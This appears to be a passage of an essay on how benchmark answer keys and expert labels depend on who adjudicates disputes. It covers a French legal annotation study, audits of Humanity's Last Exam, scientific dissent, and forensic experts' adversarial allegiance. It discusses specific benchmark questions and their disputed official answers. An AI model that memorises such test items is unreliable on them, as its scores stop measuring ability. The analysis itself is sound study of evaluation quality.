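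Floro and colleagues suggest that many of the disputed pairs may lie in Hart's penumbra, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. Their question is also narrower than the one the courts faced over the airplane, because it concerns the reasoning that a particular judge used. That judge might be able to settle some of the disputes if asked.

### A different adjudicator, a different answer key

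The third annotator sided with the first in 73.5% of the 339 disputes, but this isn't strong support for the first annotator's reading. The first annotator had said no in 256 of those disputes, so an adjudicator who rejected every disputed pair without reading it would have sided with the first annotator 75.5% of the time.

The published totals reveal what happened. Let *a* be the number of pairs the third annotator accepted out of the 83 that only the first had accepted, and *b* the number accepted out of the 256 that only the second had accepted. The third annotator accepted 25 pairs in all and sided with the first in 249:

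a + b = 25

a + (256 − b) = 249

The solution is a = 9 and b = 16. The third annotator therefore rejected most of what either colleague alone had accepted, and was stricter than both on the disputed pairs. Other adjudicators would have produced very different answer keys from the same work:

| How the 339 disputes are settled | Pairs marked "yes" in the key |
|---|---|
| Reject them all | 425 (42%) |
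| Follow the third annotator (the published key) | 450 (44%) |
| Always follow the first annotator | 508 (50%) |
| Always follow the second annotator | 681 (67%) |
| Accept them all | 764 (75%) |

The published key also mixes two standards, because the third annotator never reviewed the 425 pairs that both colleagues had accepted and might have rejected some of those too.

These choices affect which AI answers count as mistakes. The best system in the study, which combined four models, wrongly answered yes on 14.3% of the disputed pairs labeled no in the key and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of these 66 errors, or about two-thirds. Comparing that share with the third of all pairs that were disputed would exaggerate the gap, because a system can wrongly answer yes only on pairs labeled no, and 56% of those were disputed. Seven of the nine individual models showed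 a significant gap in the same direction.

On all 45 disputed pairs, one of the first two annotators had also said yes. The study counts the system's yes answers on these pairs as errors because a third lawyer disagreed.

The choice of key can even reverse a comparison between models. Floro and colleagues asked ten older open models to judge the pairs without any training on the task, and scored them against the published key and against each of the first two annotators. Three of the models illustrate the effect:

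| Model | Said "yes" | Accuracy, published key | Accuracy, first annotator | Accuracy, second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22% | 65% | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66% | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 49% | 54% | 69% |

LLaMA-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the ten models on the published key and the least accurate by the second annotator's labels, while Gemma-2-27B rose from near the bottom to the top. LLaMA usually answered no, which suits a strict key, and Gemma nearly always answered yes, which suits a generous one, so neither result is much evidence of legal skill. A correlation measure that gives little credit for mostly giving the same answer ranked Qwen-2.5-32B first under all three sets of labels. The choice of adjudicator therefore matters less when the score accounts for how often a model answers yes.

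A second adjudicator could judge the same 339 disputes without seeing the third annotator's decisions. If the two mostly agreed, that would suggest the published key reflects more than one lawyer's strictness. Mixing in a sample of the 425 undisputed "yes" pairs, without marking them as such, would also show whether a strict reader rejects answers that the first two annotators both accepted.

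## Unsettled science: one set of answers, several error rates

In the French legal study, the answer key depended on who settled the disputes. Many scientific questions, by contrast, have answers that don't depend on what reviewers think, but reviewers still have to find them. For one well-known science exam for AI models, reviewers have published error rates from about 15% to 29%.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected from academics and other specialists. Each question has a short official answer, so a computer can grade a model's responses. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) calls the questions "precise and unambiguous".

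### A wrong answer makes a question look hard

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. Several AI models tried each question before a human reviewer saw it, and a question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempted submissions passed this stage.

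Models can fail a question because it is difficult or because its official answer is wrong. In the second case, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. The filter therefore selects for wrong official answers, even if every author is honest. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and the models fail all of them, but fail only 15% of sound questions. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 flawed questions and about 143 sound ones would pass the filter, so 26% of the questions that reached human reviewers would be flawed. These rates are invented, but under them 19% of submissions would pass, which is close to the real proportion.

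The human reviewers had graduate degrees in relevant fields, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. That limit is understandable with 13,000 questions to review, but five minutes is rarely enough to find a mistake in a long derivation. Authors could earn money and credit by writing questions the models got wrong, and had no comparable reward for spending another day checking their own answers.

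After releasing the exam, the organisers invited the public to report errors. Scale AI removed the questions that people had correctly reported as flawed by March 2025 and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April. It also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. That makes sense for a test of difficult knowledge, but it may have raised the share of official answers that conflict with published research, because Scale AI was likely to remove a question if a search turned up the official answer but kept it if the search turned up a different one.

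### What each audit counted

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, reported that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, give or take 3.7 points. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, an AI agent named Crow searched the literature for evidence on 321 questions, and independent experts also reviewed answers. About 50% of the answers had support in the literature, and roughly 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls the 29% "incorrect or misleading", which is a looser description than direct conflict with evidence.

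One of FutureHouse's example questions is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, which physicists have made only a few atoms at a time and which decays in about a millisecond. The official answer has some support because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table. But chemists predict that it would be solid at room temperature and would react with other elements. Whether the answer is wrong depends on whether "noble gas" means any element in that column or only one that behaves as an unreactive gas.

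Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, ran their own audits before its final release. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. When a student disagreed with an official answer, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's author until all three reached a consensus. Phan and colleagues used the first sample to find common faults and remove similar questions. They estimated the remaining expert disagreement rate at 15.4% for the public set.

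An author's reply can correct a reviewer who has misread a question or doesn't know an obscure result. But authors had a stake in keeping their questions, and a student might defer to a specialist who was wrong. FutureHouse's procedure didn't include a reply from the authors, so reviewers' mistakes could go uncorrected. The 15.4% may therefore be too low and the 29% too high, although the two figures also cover different subjects.

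After FutureHouse's report, the benchmark's makers had several experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. This is the clearest evidence that the counting rule affects the result, because the questions and the experts' opinions were the same in both cases.

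Simple arithmetic shows why neither rule is safe. Suppose three experts independently review each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers but notices only a third of real mistakes.

| Rule for flagging a question | Sound answers flagged | Real mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 14% | 70% |
| At least two objections | 0.7% | 26% |

The stricter rule almost never flags a sound answer, but it misses three-quarters of the mistakes. Letting the experts talk to each other can help. Phan and colleagues report that sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the official answer and that the others had missed.

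They also dispute what FutureHouse treated as evidence. Some question writers drew on their own laboratory experience, which a literature search may never find. That is a fair explanation when an answer has no published support. It is less persuasive when published research contradicts the answer. The research may be wrong, but outsiders can examine it, while they have only the question writer's word for the answer.

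### Correcting the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its official answer and its worked solution separately. AI models then attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts decided which questions to keep. If a question seemed repairable, two outside groups independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose one or combined them. The people who wrote the original questions had no part in this.

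The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Some of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it would be misleading to treat the 46% of questions revised as an error rate. The published scores can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or official answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam and by 38.04 points on those questions. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

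The true share of defective questions could be higher, because the 689 uncertain ones are another 28% of the full exam. Zhai and colleagues used this label when experts could not resolve a disagreement, or when an answer rested on unusual assumptions or required knowledge that the team lacked. They concentrated their repairs on mathematics, the natural sciences and computer science. Among the humanities and social science questions that failed the first check, they marked about three-quarters of the worked solutions as uncertain and almost none as invalid. These labels reflect the difficulty of checking the solutions more than their quality.

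The models' higher scores, which Zhai and colleagues treat as evidence that the corrections work, are weaker evidence than they appear because the experts had seen AI answers while deciding what to correct. If those answers influenced the corrections, the models' scores would rise even where a correction was wrong.

In the most recent audit, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning. They judged 16 of the official answers unphysical or incorrect and reported them to the organisers. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, allowing for chance alone.

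Their figure also depends on what counts as a defect. They set aside 90 of the questions for their main study, then dropped 11 that were ill-posed, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. They corrected the official answer to 14 of the other 79. In total, 25 of the 90 questions, or 28%, had a defect.

In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models sound solutions to physics problems, along with a false answer described as correct. The models reported errors in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning, where there was none. An AI model used as an auditor may therefore report a nonexistent error in a correct solution if the official answer is wrong.

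| Audit | What counted against a question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | Conflict with published evidence | 29% |
| The same audit | Conflict, or a verdict that depends on interpretation | About 50% |
| Phan and colleagues, public set | Disagreement that survived discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| The same team, biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement under a rule using several reviewers | About 18% |
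| The same reviews | One dissenting expert | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues, text-only exam | A change to the question or official answer | About 26% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | An unphysical or incorrect official answer | 16% |
| The same team, main study | An incorrect answer or a badly posed question | 28% |

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Those scores can't show that the remaining answers are right. How far the new version can be trusted depends on who reviewed each question, whether its author could reply, and how many objections it took to remove it. Removing every question that any expert disputed would also remove sound questions on subjects where experts still disagree.

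### A plain mistake and two disputed answers

One of the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected asked the reader to identify a lipid (a fatty molecule) attached to a protein. Three copies of the protein and three of the lipid form a single complex, so the reader can subtract the proteins' mass and divide by three. But the question contained incorrect masses, so no lipid could satisfy the equation. With the corrected figures, the complex weighs 101,553 daltons and each protein 32,350:

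(101,553 − 3 × 32,350) / 3 = 1,501 daltons

That mass fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in the membranes of bacteria and mitochondria. The original masses do not add up under any interpretation of the chemistry, so this was plainly a mistake.

Their correction to a computer science question is more debatable. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way to make a language model write faster. A quick draft model proposes the next words, and the main model accepts or rejects each one by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it. On average, the share it accepts is:

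acceptance rate = sum over all possible words of min(draft probability, main probability)

The question was what rate to expect in a test that uses the same model in both roles. The official answer was "less than 1". Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because identical probabilities always add up to 1.

The original author had a reason, though. Graphics chips often generate words one at a time and check several at once using different routines, which round numbers differently. If only two words are possible, and the draft gives them probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 while the main model gives both 0.500, the rate is 0.499 + 0.500 = 0.999. An engineer testing a real program might well see a rate like this. Zhai and colleagues classify the original answer as incorrect, but it would be fairer to say the question didn't specify whether it was about the algorithm or a program running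 on a chip.

Yeadon and colleagues dropped a physics question that had a similar problem. It used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a piece of metal to the number of loading cycles it survives, and required the reader to choose a maximum number of cycles. The official answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. If stress varies with the number of cycles to the power −0.1, a plausible exponent, choosing 1 million gives a stress 26% higher. An automatic grader would mark that answer wrong, although both answers are defensible.

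### When dissent does harm

These disputes are mostly about wording and convention. But a contributor may also reject what nearly all specialists in a field believe, and a developer then has to decide whether to keep the answer. The contributor may be an honest dissenter who has noticed something the others missed. However, companies have also paid for scientific dissent to delay regulation. An American tobacco company, describing its strategy in a 1969 memo, wrote that "Doubt is our product".

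Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify harmful dissent in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They argue that some dissent slows science down. Researchers have to spend their time answering poor objections, and fear of attack leads some to avoid a topic or understate their conclusions. In their account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

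- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- It protects producers from the risk of needless regulation at the cost of exposing the public to greater danger.
- The two risks fall largely on different people.

The account's main advantage is that people can apply it without knowing what the dissenter privately believes. It also gives them no reason to condemn research merely because industry paid for it.

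Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test is reliable. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they examine three kinds of criteria: bad faith, breaking the rules of science, and imposing unfair risks. Motives are hard to establish, and a dissenter with bad motives may still have good evidence. Scientists disagree about the rules, and valuable dissent sometimes challenges them. People can also reasonably disagree about which risks are fair. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that campaigns against bad dissent can silence honest scientists. They would rather address the reasons people distrust science.

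Boaz Miller defended the search for criteria for identifying inappropriate dissent in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021). His conditions include an unjust distribution of risk, a standard of evidence outside the range that scientists accept, and origins in a politically illegitimate process, such as a company's covert campaign to block regulation. The last condition fits the tobacco industry well, but most of the companies' internal records became public only in the 1990s, decades after their campaign began.

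### Two dissenters, judged at the time

In the early 1980s most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers. They had some evidence against a bacterial cause. In 1954 Eddy Palmer had found no bacteria living in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, probably because his stain didn't show the bacteria. In 1984 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, reported spiral bacteria in 58 of 100 patients who had come for a stomach examination, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers.

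This was only a correlation. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. Much stronger evidence came in 1988, when he and his colleagues published a trial in patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year of healing, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

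A reviewer in 1984 could fairly have called the bacterial theory unproven, but would have been wrong to reject it as incompetent, because Marshall and Warren had published their evidence and anyone could look for the bacteria. Biddle and Leuschner's account sensibly does not count this dissent as harmful. An experiment on oneself may fall short of normal standards, but the dissent did not protect producers at the public's expense. Judging the two sides by financial interest alone would have made the consensus look more suspect, because the makers of acid-reducing drugs profited from it.

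The British statistician Ronald Fisher is a harder case. In the late 1950s he argued that researchers had not shown that smoking causes lung cancer. He suggested that some people's genes might make them likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. He also pointed to an odd result in the leading British study: smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other patients who smoked to say they inhaled. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but he was also a pipe smoker and a lifelong critic of careless causal claims, so he may have been sincere. His objection was legitimate at first and probably didn't violate the standards of the time. If so, it would not be harmful on Biddle and Leuschner's account, although it served the industry's purposes.

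Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the genetic argument in 1959 without discussing Fisher's motives. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking had no effect and a gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers:

share of smokers with the gene / share of non-smokers with the gene ≥ 9

If 10% of non-smokers carried the trait, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would be impossible, because 9 × 12% is more than 100%. Nobody had found a gene or any other trait that was close to nine times as common among smokers.

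After 1959, a scientist who repeated the genetic objection without addressing this calculation was ignoring a strong reply, whether for money or out of stubbornness. The philosopher Helen Longino has long argued that a scientific community must respond to criticism, and the same standard can apply to dissenters. This standard separates good dissent from poor more reliably than guesses about motive do, but only after someone has answered the objection and the dissenter has had time to reply. None of the proposed criteria could have reliably distinguished an honest Fisher from one swayed by money when he first raised the objection. A contributor who submits one answer and moves to another project may never have to respond to criticism.

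## How an idiosyncratic or motivated view passes as expertise

The quality of Ronald Fisher's argument about smoking did not depend on whether tobacco money influenced it. Likewise, the quality of a contributor's answer to a contested question does not depend on why the contributor chose it. Competent colleagues may accept the answer as reasoned even if the contributor chose it for a strange or selfish reason. Whether a developer can discover that reason depends on what it collects besides the answer.

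### Four contributors, one answer

Suppose four psychiatrists compare the short and long chatbot replies to the message about suicide, and all four choose the long one, which responds to the person before giving the crisis line.

| Contributor | Believes the long reply is better? | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno, member of a minority school | Yes | She and a body of colleagues expect it to lead more people to call |
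| Lund, an eccentric | Yes | He thinks chatbots should answer with poems, and the long reply is closer to one |
| Ito, unconsciously loyal to an interest | Yes | She advises a company whose chatbot holds long conversations, but thinks this hasn't affected her |
| Brandt, who means to slant the model | He doesn't care | He advises the same company and wants other chatbots to copy its style |

Lund's view is idiosyncratic because it is sincere but almost nobody shares it. Ito and Brandt both hold motivated views, although only Brandt knows it. Hall, the psychiatrist who promotes short replies for his own client, does the same thing as Brandt, but for the opposite side of the dispute.

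If the four people record only which reply is better, their records will be identical. If they also have to give reasons, Lund will probably write about poems and fail the legal test's requirement of peer support. The other three can all write that a warm opening may lead more people to call, and Moreno and Ito will both believe it.

Real people don't fit neatly into these categories. Moreno might start advising the company because she already liked its approach, and after a year even she couldn't say how much of her opinion came from the job. Bernstein, an American law professor, describes similar problems with expert witnesses in *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (2007). Some are "hired guns" who knowingly adapt their opinions, some drift towards their employer's view without noticing, and lawyers choose others because they already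 hold a convenient view.

### An experiment on 108 forensic experts

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether experts' judgments shift towards the side that hires them, a tendency known as adversarial allegiance. They gave 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in assessing sex offenders. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 of them returned about three weeks later to score files, at $100 each, for what they believed was a real legal case.

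Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a random half that he worked for the defence and the rest that he worked for the prosecution. He told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and the prosecution group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted at more paid work, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes.

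In fact, everyone scored the same three files from real cases, and some also scored a fourth about an offender with few psychopathic traits. The researchers discarded data from four participants who saw through the deception. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, puts the number of experts at 99, perhaps because of further exclusions.

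The experts used two instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99R. The PCL-R rates psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40 and requires evaluators to judge, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates the risk of sexual reoffending on a scale up to 12, mostly from recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

Short reports the effect of which side hired the expert as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert does. Without allegiance, that chance would be 50%.

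| Instrument | Room for judgment | Effect size (*d*) | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | More | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | Less | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The side that experts believed had hired them clearly affected scores more on the instrument that depends more on judgment. Accounts differ on whether it affected Static-99R scores at all. Short reports no statistically significant difference, while RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a repost of a forensic psychologist's article, reports one in one of four cases. A study of about 100 experts could easily miss a small effect.

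On the three main cases, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution's expert scored more than six points above the defence's in 29% of possible pairings, although normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. This comparison overstates the effect of allegiance, because the 3% figure assumes that experts otherwise agree about as closely as the instrument's published measurement error implies.

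These experts varied much more than that. A three-point shift with a *d* of 0.75, for example, implies a standard deviation of 4 points among experts on the same side. With that spread and no allegiance, about 14% of pairs would differ by more than six points in the prosecution's direction. Adding the three-point shift raises the figure to 30%, very close to what the researchers found. Allegiance therefore roughly doubled the number of large gaps, and the others came from ordinary disagreement.

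The two sides' scores also overlapped widely, so nobody could have told from one score which side had hired the expert. In one case, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34, according to RSOL Wisconsin. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which experts had shifted their scores, since each expert worked for only one side. They found no small group of extreme scorers behind the effect, and experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't predict it.

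The experts were no better at recognising allegiance in themselves. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. Ito would probably also attribute the risk to other people.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) treats the effect as mainly unconscious but adds that some participants may have been trying to act as hired guns. The hint of future work gave them a reason to. The experiment shows that which side hired the participants affected the scores they gave, but it can't show how many were like Ito and how many like Brandt.

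### Experts who already lean

*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) distinguishes allegiance, where an expert's opinion changes after one side hires them, from selection, where lawyers hire experts who already favour their side. The 2013 experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so selection can't explain its results.

In real trials, both selection and allegiance can affect scores. Short cites an earlier study of 23 trials in Texas, in which opposing experts' PCL-R scores differed by *d* = 1.03. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* gives typical averages of about 24 for prosecution experts and 18 for defence experts assessing the same people, twice the gap in the experiment. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because experts in real cases may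 work with a lawyer for weeks and gather their own information, which could also strengthen allegiance.

Experts can also differ consistently for reasons unrelated to who hires them. The same Palo Alto article describes an analysis of 558 offenders in Texas in which differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in PCL-R scores, far more than the 2.4% that physicians accounted for in HealthBench. An evaluator who scores harshly whichever side hires them has an idiosyncrasy, and only scores that change with the hiring side would suggest allegiance.

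Bernstein shows how much the selection of experts alone can mislead a jury. Suppose 42 of the country's 50 Picasso experts think a painting is genuine and eight think it is a fake. Each side in a lawsuit can find several experts who sincerely support its position, and the jury will think the profession is evenly divided when 84% of it believes the painting is genuine. An AI developer who tries to be fair by recruiting equal numbers from two schools of thought would create the same false impression when one school is much larger.

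Lawyers can often predict what an expert will say. Robertson (2014), in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, cites a study of doctors who frequently testified about neurological birth injuries. Only 21% of them divided their cases almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

Experts also choose which work to accept, and their choices can reflect their views. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in a death penalty case. About 68% would work for either side or the court, 20% would refuse all such work, and 9% would work for the defence, or the defence and the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 9% were on average the most opposed to the death penalty, and those who refused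 all such work were more opposed than those who would take part.

These were answers to a questionnaire, so actual choices might differ. But something similar could happen when a company advertises for psychiatrists to train a chatbot. Those who think chatbots should never discuss suicide may not apply, so the group would underrepresent their view from the start. Randomly assigning tasks within the group wouldn't correct this.

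### Later experiments

Other studies have usually found allegiance, but not in every judgment. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter that found roughly the opposite of what its title says. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old. When the interview was reasonably sound, the points that experts planned to stress in court favoured the side that had approached them. When the interview was full of leading questions, this bias disappeared. Experts' ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not differ significantly by side in either case.

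Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split. They had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The difference was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 and barely reached significance. Two earlier teams used the same materials as each other, but only one found that participants favoured their assigned side.

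If this pattern is real, it complicates the review of contributors' work. Reviewers ask for reasons to help them judge an answer, but allegiance may change which reasons an expert gives even when it doesn't change the verdict.

Attempts to remove allegiance have mostly failed. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare competing explanations in a structured table, but this made no significant difference. Short told some participants about an expert's duty of impartiality and also found no effect, though with 38 participants she could have detected only a large one. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had opposing experts write a joint report before testifying in a simulated case, and the two sides still differed by a *d* of 1.87. That figure reflects both allegiance and selection, because the researchers had classed participants as favouring the prosecution or the defence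 based on their existing attitudes.

Robertson proposes blinding, in which an intermediary chooses a competent expert at random and does not reveal which side asked for the opinion. Developers could likewise hide which company wants the data or produced each reply. This would help prevent bias from loyalty to the client, but not from Ito's loyalty to a company outside the project if she could recognise the style of its replies.

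### Why reviewing one answer can't expose a motive

These findings support a general argument about review:

1. A reviewer sees the answer, the reasons given for it and the contributor's credentials.
2. The defensible range of a contested question contains more than one answer.
3. A motivated contributor can choose an answer within that range and give the reasons an honest supporter would give.

The reviewer may therefore see identical submissions from Moreno and Brandt, in which case even a cleverer reviewer couldn't tell Moreno from Brandt. The argument is valid, but each premise holds only within limits.

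The range of defensible answers is sometimes narrow. If both replies contained a dead crisis line, no school of psychiatry would defend leaving it there. McAuliff and Arter's experts showed no bias in what they planned to stress when the interview's faults were glaring, and Static-99R scores varied less with the side that hired the evaluator than PCL-R scores did. More precise questions should therefore reduce how much a motive can affect the answer, though some of the bias may shift to how experts report and interpret it. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that their ways of reporting and interpreting the same instrument differed with the side they usually worked for. For example, evaluators choose which group of past offenders to compare a score with, and a high-risk group makes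 the same score look more alarming.

A motivated contributor can achieve only a limited amount with one answer that stays within the range competent experts would accept. A contributor who goes further produces answers that other experts will reject. AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* describes a study of 492 chest X-rays from American lawsuits. The researchers had collected films that doctors working for the plaintiffs' lawyers called positive, so it is unsurprising that those doctors had found lung abnormalities in 95.9% of them. Six independent consultants reread the films and found abnormalities in only 4.5% of their readings. These second opinions showed that the original readings were unreliable without anyone having to establish a motive.

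The best reply to the argument is that developers partly decide what a reviewer sees. They can ask contributors for sources and require them to disclose their interests.

Asking for sources does narrow the range of defensible claims. If Brandt writes that long replies lead more people to call, a reviewer can ask for the study and check whether its participants were suicidal and whether anyone counted the calls. Without such a study, Brandt can defend only the weaker claim that long replies *may* have this effect. Supporters of short replies would have to weaken their claims in the same way. Both choices would still be defensible, so asking for sources helps least on the most contested questions.

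Disclosure shows that an expert has an interest, but not how it affected their judgment. If Moreno, Ito and Brandt all advised the same company, they would make the same disclosure. Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides themselves, so they had better information than any disclosure form could provide, but they still couldn't identify the experts who had shifted. Brandt could also lie, although a developer can check a disclosure against company websites and published papers.

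A form that covers only money would miss other loyalties. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) reviewed studies of three risk instruments, including the Static-99. The instruments predicted reoffending better in studies by their own authors (average correlation 0.37) than in studies by independent researchers (0.28). Authors may use their own instruments more carefully, but they also have a reputation to protect. A psychiatrist who invented a method of crisis counselling has a similar stake in chatbots that use it.

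Disclosure is still worth requiring. A developer can give the task to somebody else, or examine that contributor's other answers sooner.

### What only a set of cases can reveal

American lawsuits over silica dust show why it can help to look at more than one claim. Silicosis and asbestosis are lung diseases with different causes, and Weill (2005), a doctor testifying before a Senate committee, said that very few people have both. Yet he described many cases in which a worker was diagnosed with one disease and later the other from the same clinical information, for use in separate lawsuits. Someone who checked only the silicosis claim could miss this.

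*In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation* (Jack, 2005) involved more than 10,000 plaintiffs, and the court had to consider whether the diagnosing doctors had used reliable methods. One screening company had helped to generate about 6,757 of the claims. At least 4,031 of its plaintiffs, about 60%, had previously filed asbestosis claims, according to a report on the website of Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2010), a law firm that defends companies and so has an interest in the matter. Doctors rarely see silicosis and asbestosis in the same patient, so that share is far too high. It discredits the diagnoses as a group but doesn't establish what any one doctor intended.

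None of these works documents an expert slanting an AI model's training data, so they don't show how often it happens. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it is rare, because developers seldom publish each contributor's answers and a reviewer who sees one answer at a time would rarely notice a slant.

### What 36 answers can show

A developer who keeps each contributor's answers can check them for bias toward one side. Suppose the developer picks a set of contested questions and decides in advance which answer to each counts as side A. In this example, an unbiased expert takes side A half the time, and a biased one takes it 80% of the time.

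Each answer then changes the odds that a contributor leans. An answer for side A is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from a leaning expert as from an unbiased one, so it multiplies the odds by 1.6. An answer for side B multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. To find how quickly the evidence builds up, the developer can add logarithms instead of multiplying. If the contributor really leans, the average gain per answer is:

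0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.193

Reaching evidence of 1,000 to 1 takes about 36 answers, which is ln(1,000) = 6.91 divided by 0.193. A contributor who took side A on 29 of 36 questions would have produced evidence of about 1,360 to 1. Taking side A on 28 of 36 would reduce that to 340 to 1.

This evidence is not conclusive on its own, because such contributors may be rare. If one in 1,000 leans this way, the odds that a given contributor does start at 1 to 999. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 brings them to about even, so an accusation at that point would be wrong about half the time. Another 36 answers with the same pattern would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1.

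Disclosure helps here because it changes the starting odds. If one in 20 contributors who advise chatbot companies leans this way, the odds for Ito or Brandt start at 1 to 19. The same 36 answers would raise them to about 53 to 1.

The calculation depends on how it models an unbiased expert. A profession may be evenly divided because each expert sometimes favours A and sometimes B, or because half its members always favour A and half always favour B. In the second case, 36 answers for side A would be ordinary. They would also be ordinary if the 36 questions were one question in different words, since a single sincere belief would determine every answer. The developer therefore needs questions on which the same honest expert might go either way, and should estimate the 50% from real contributors.

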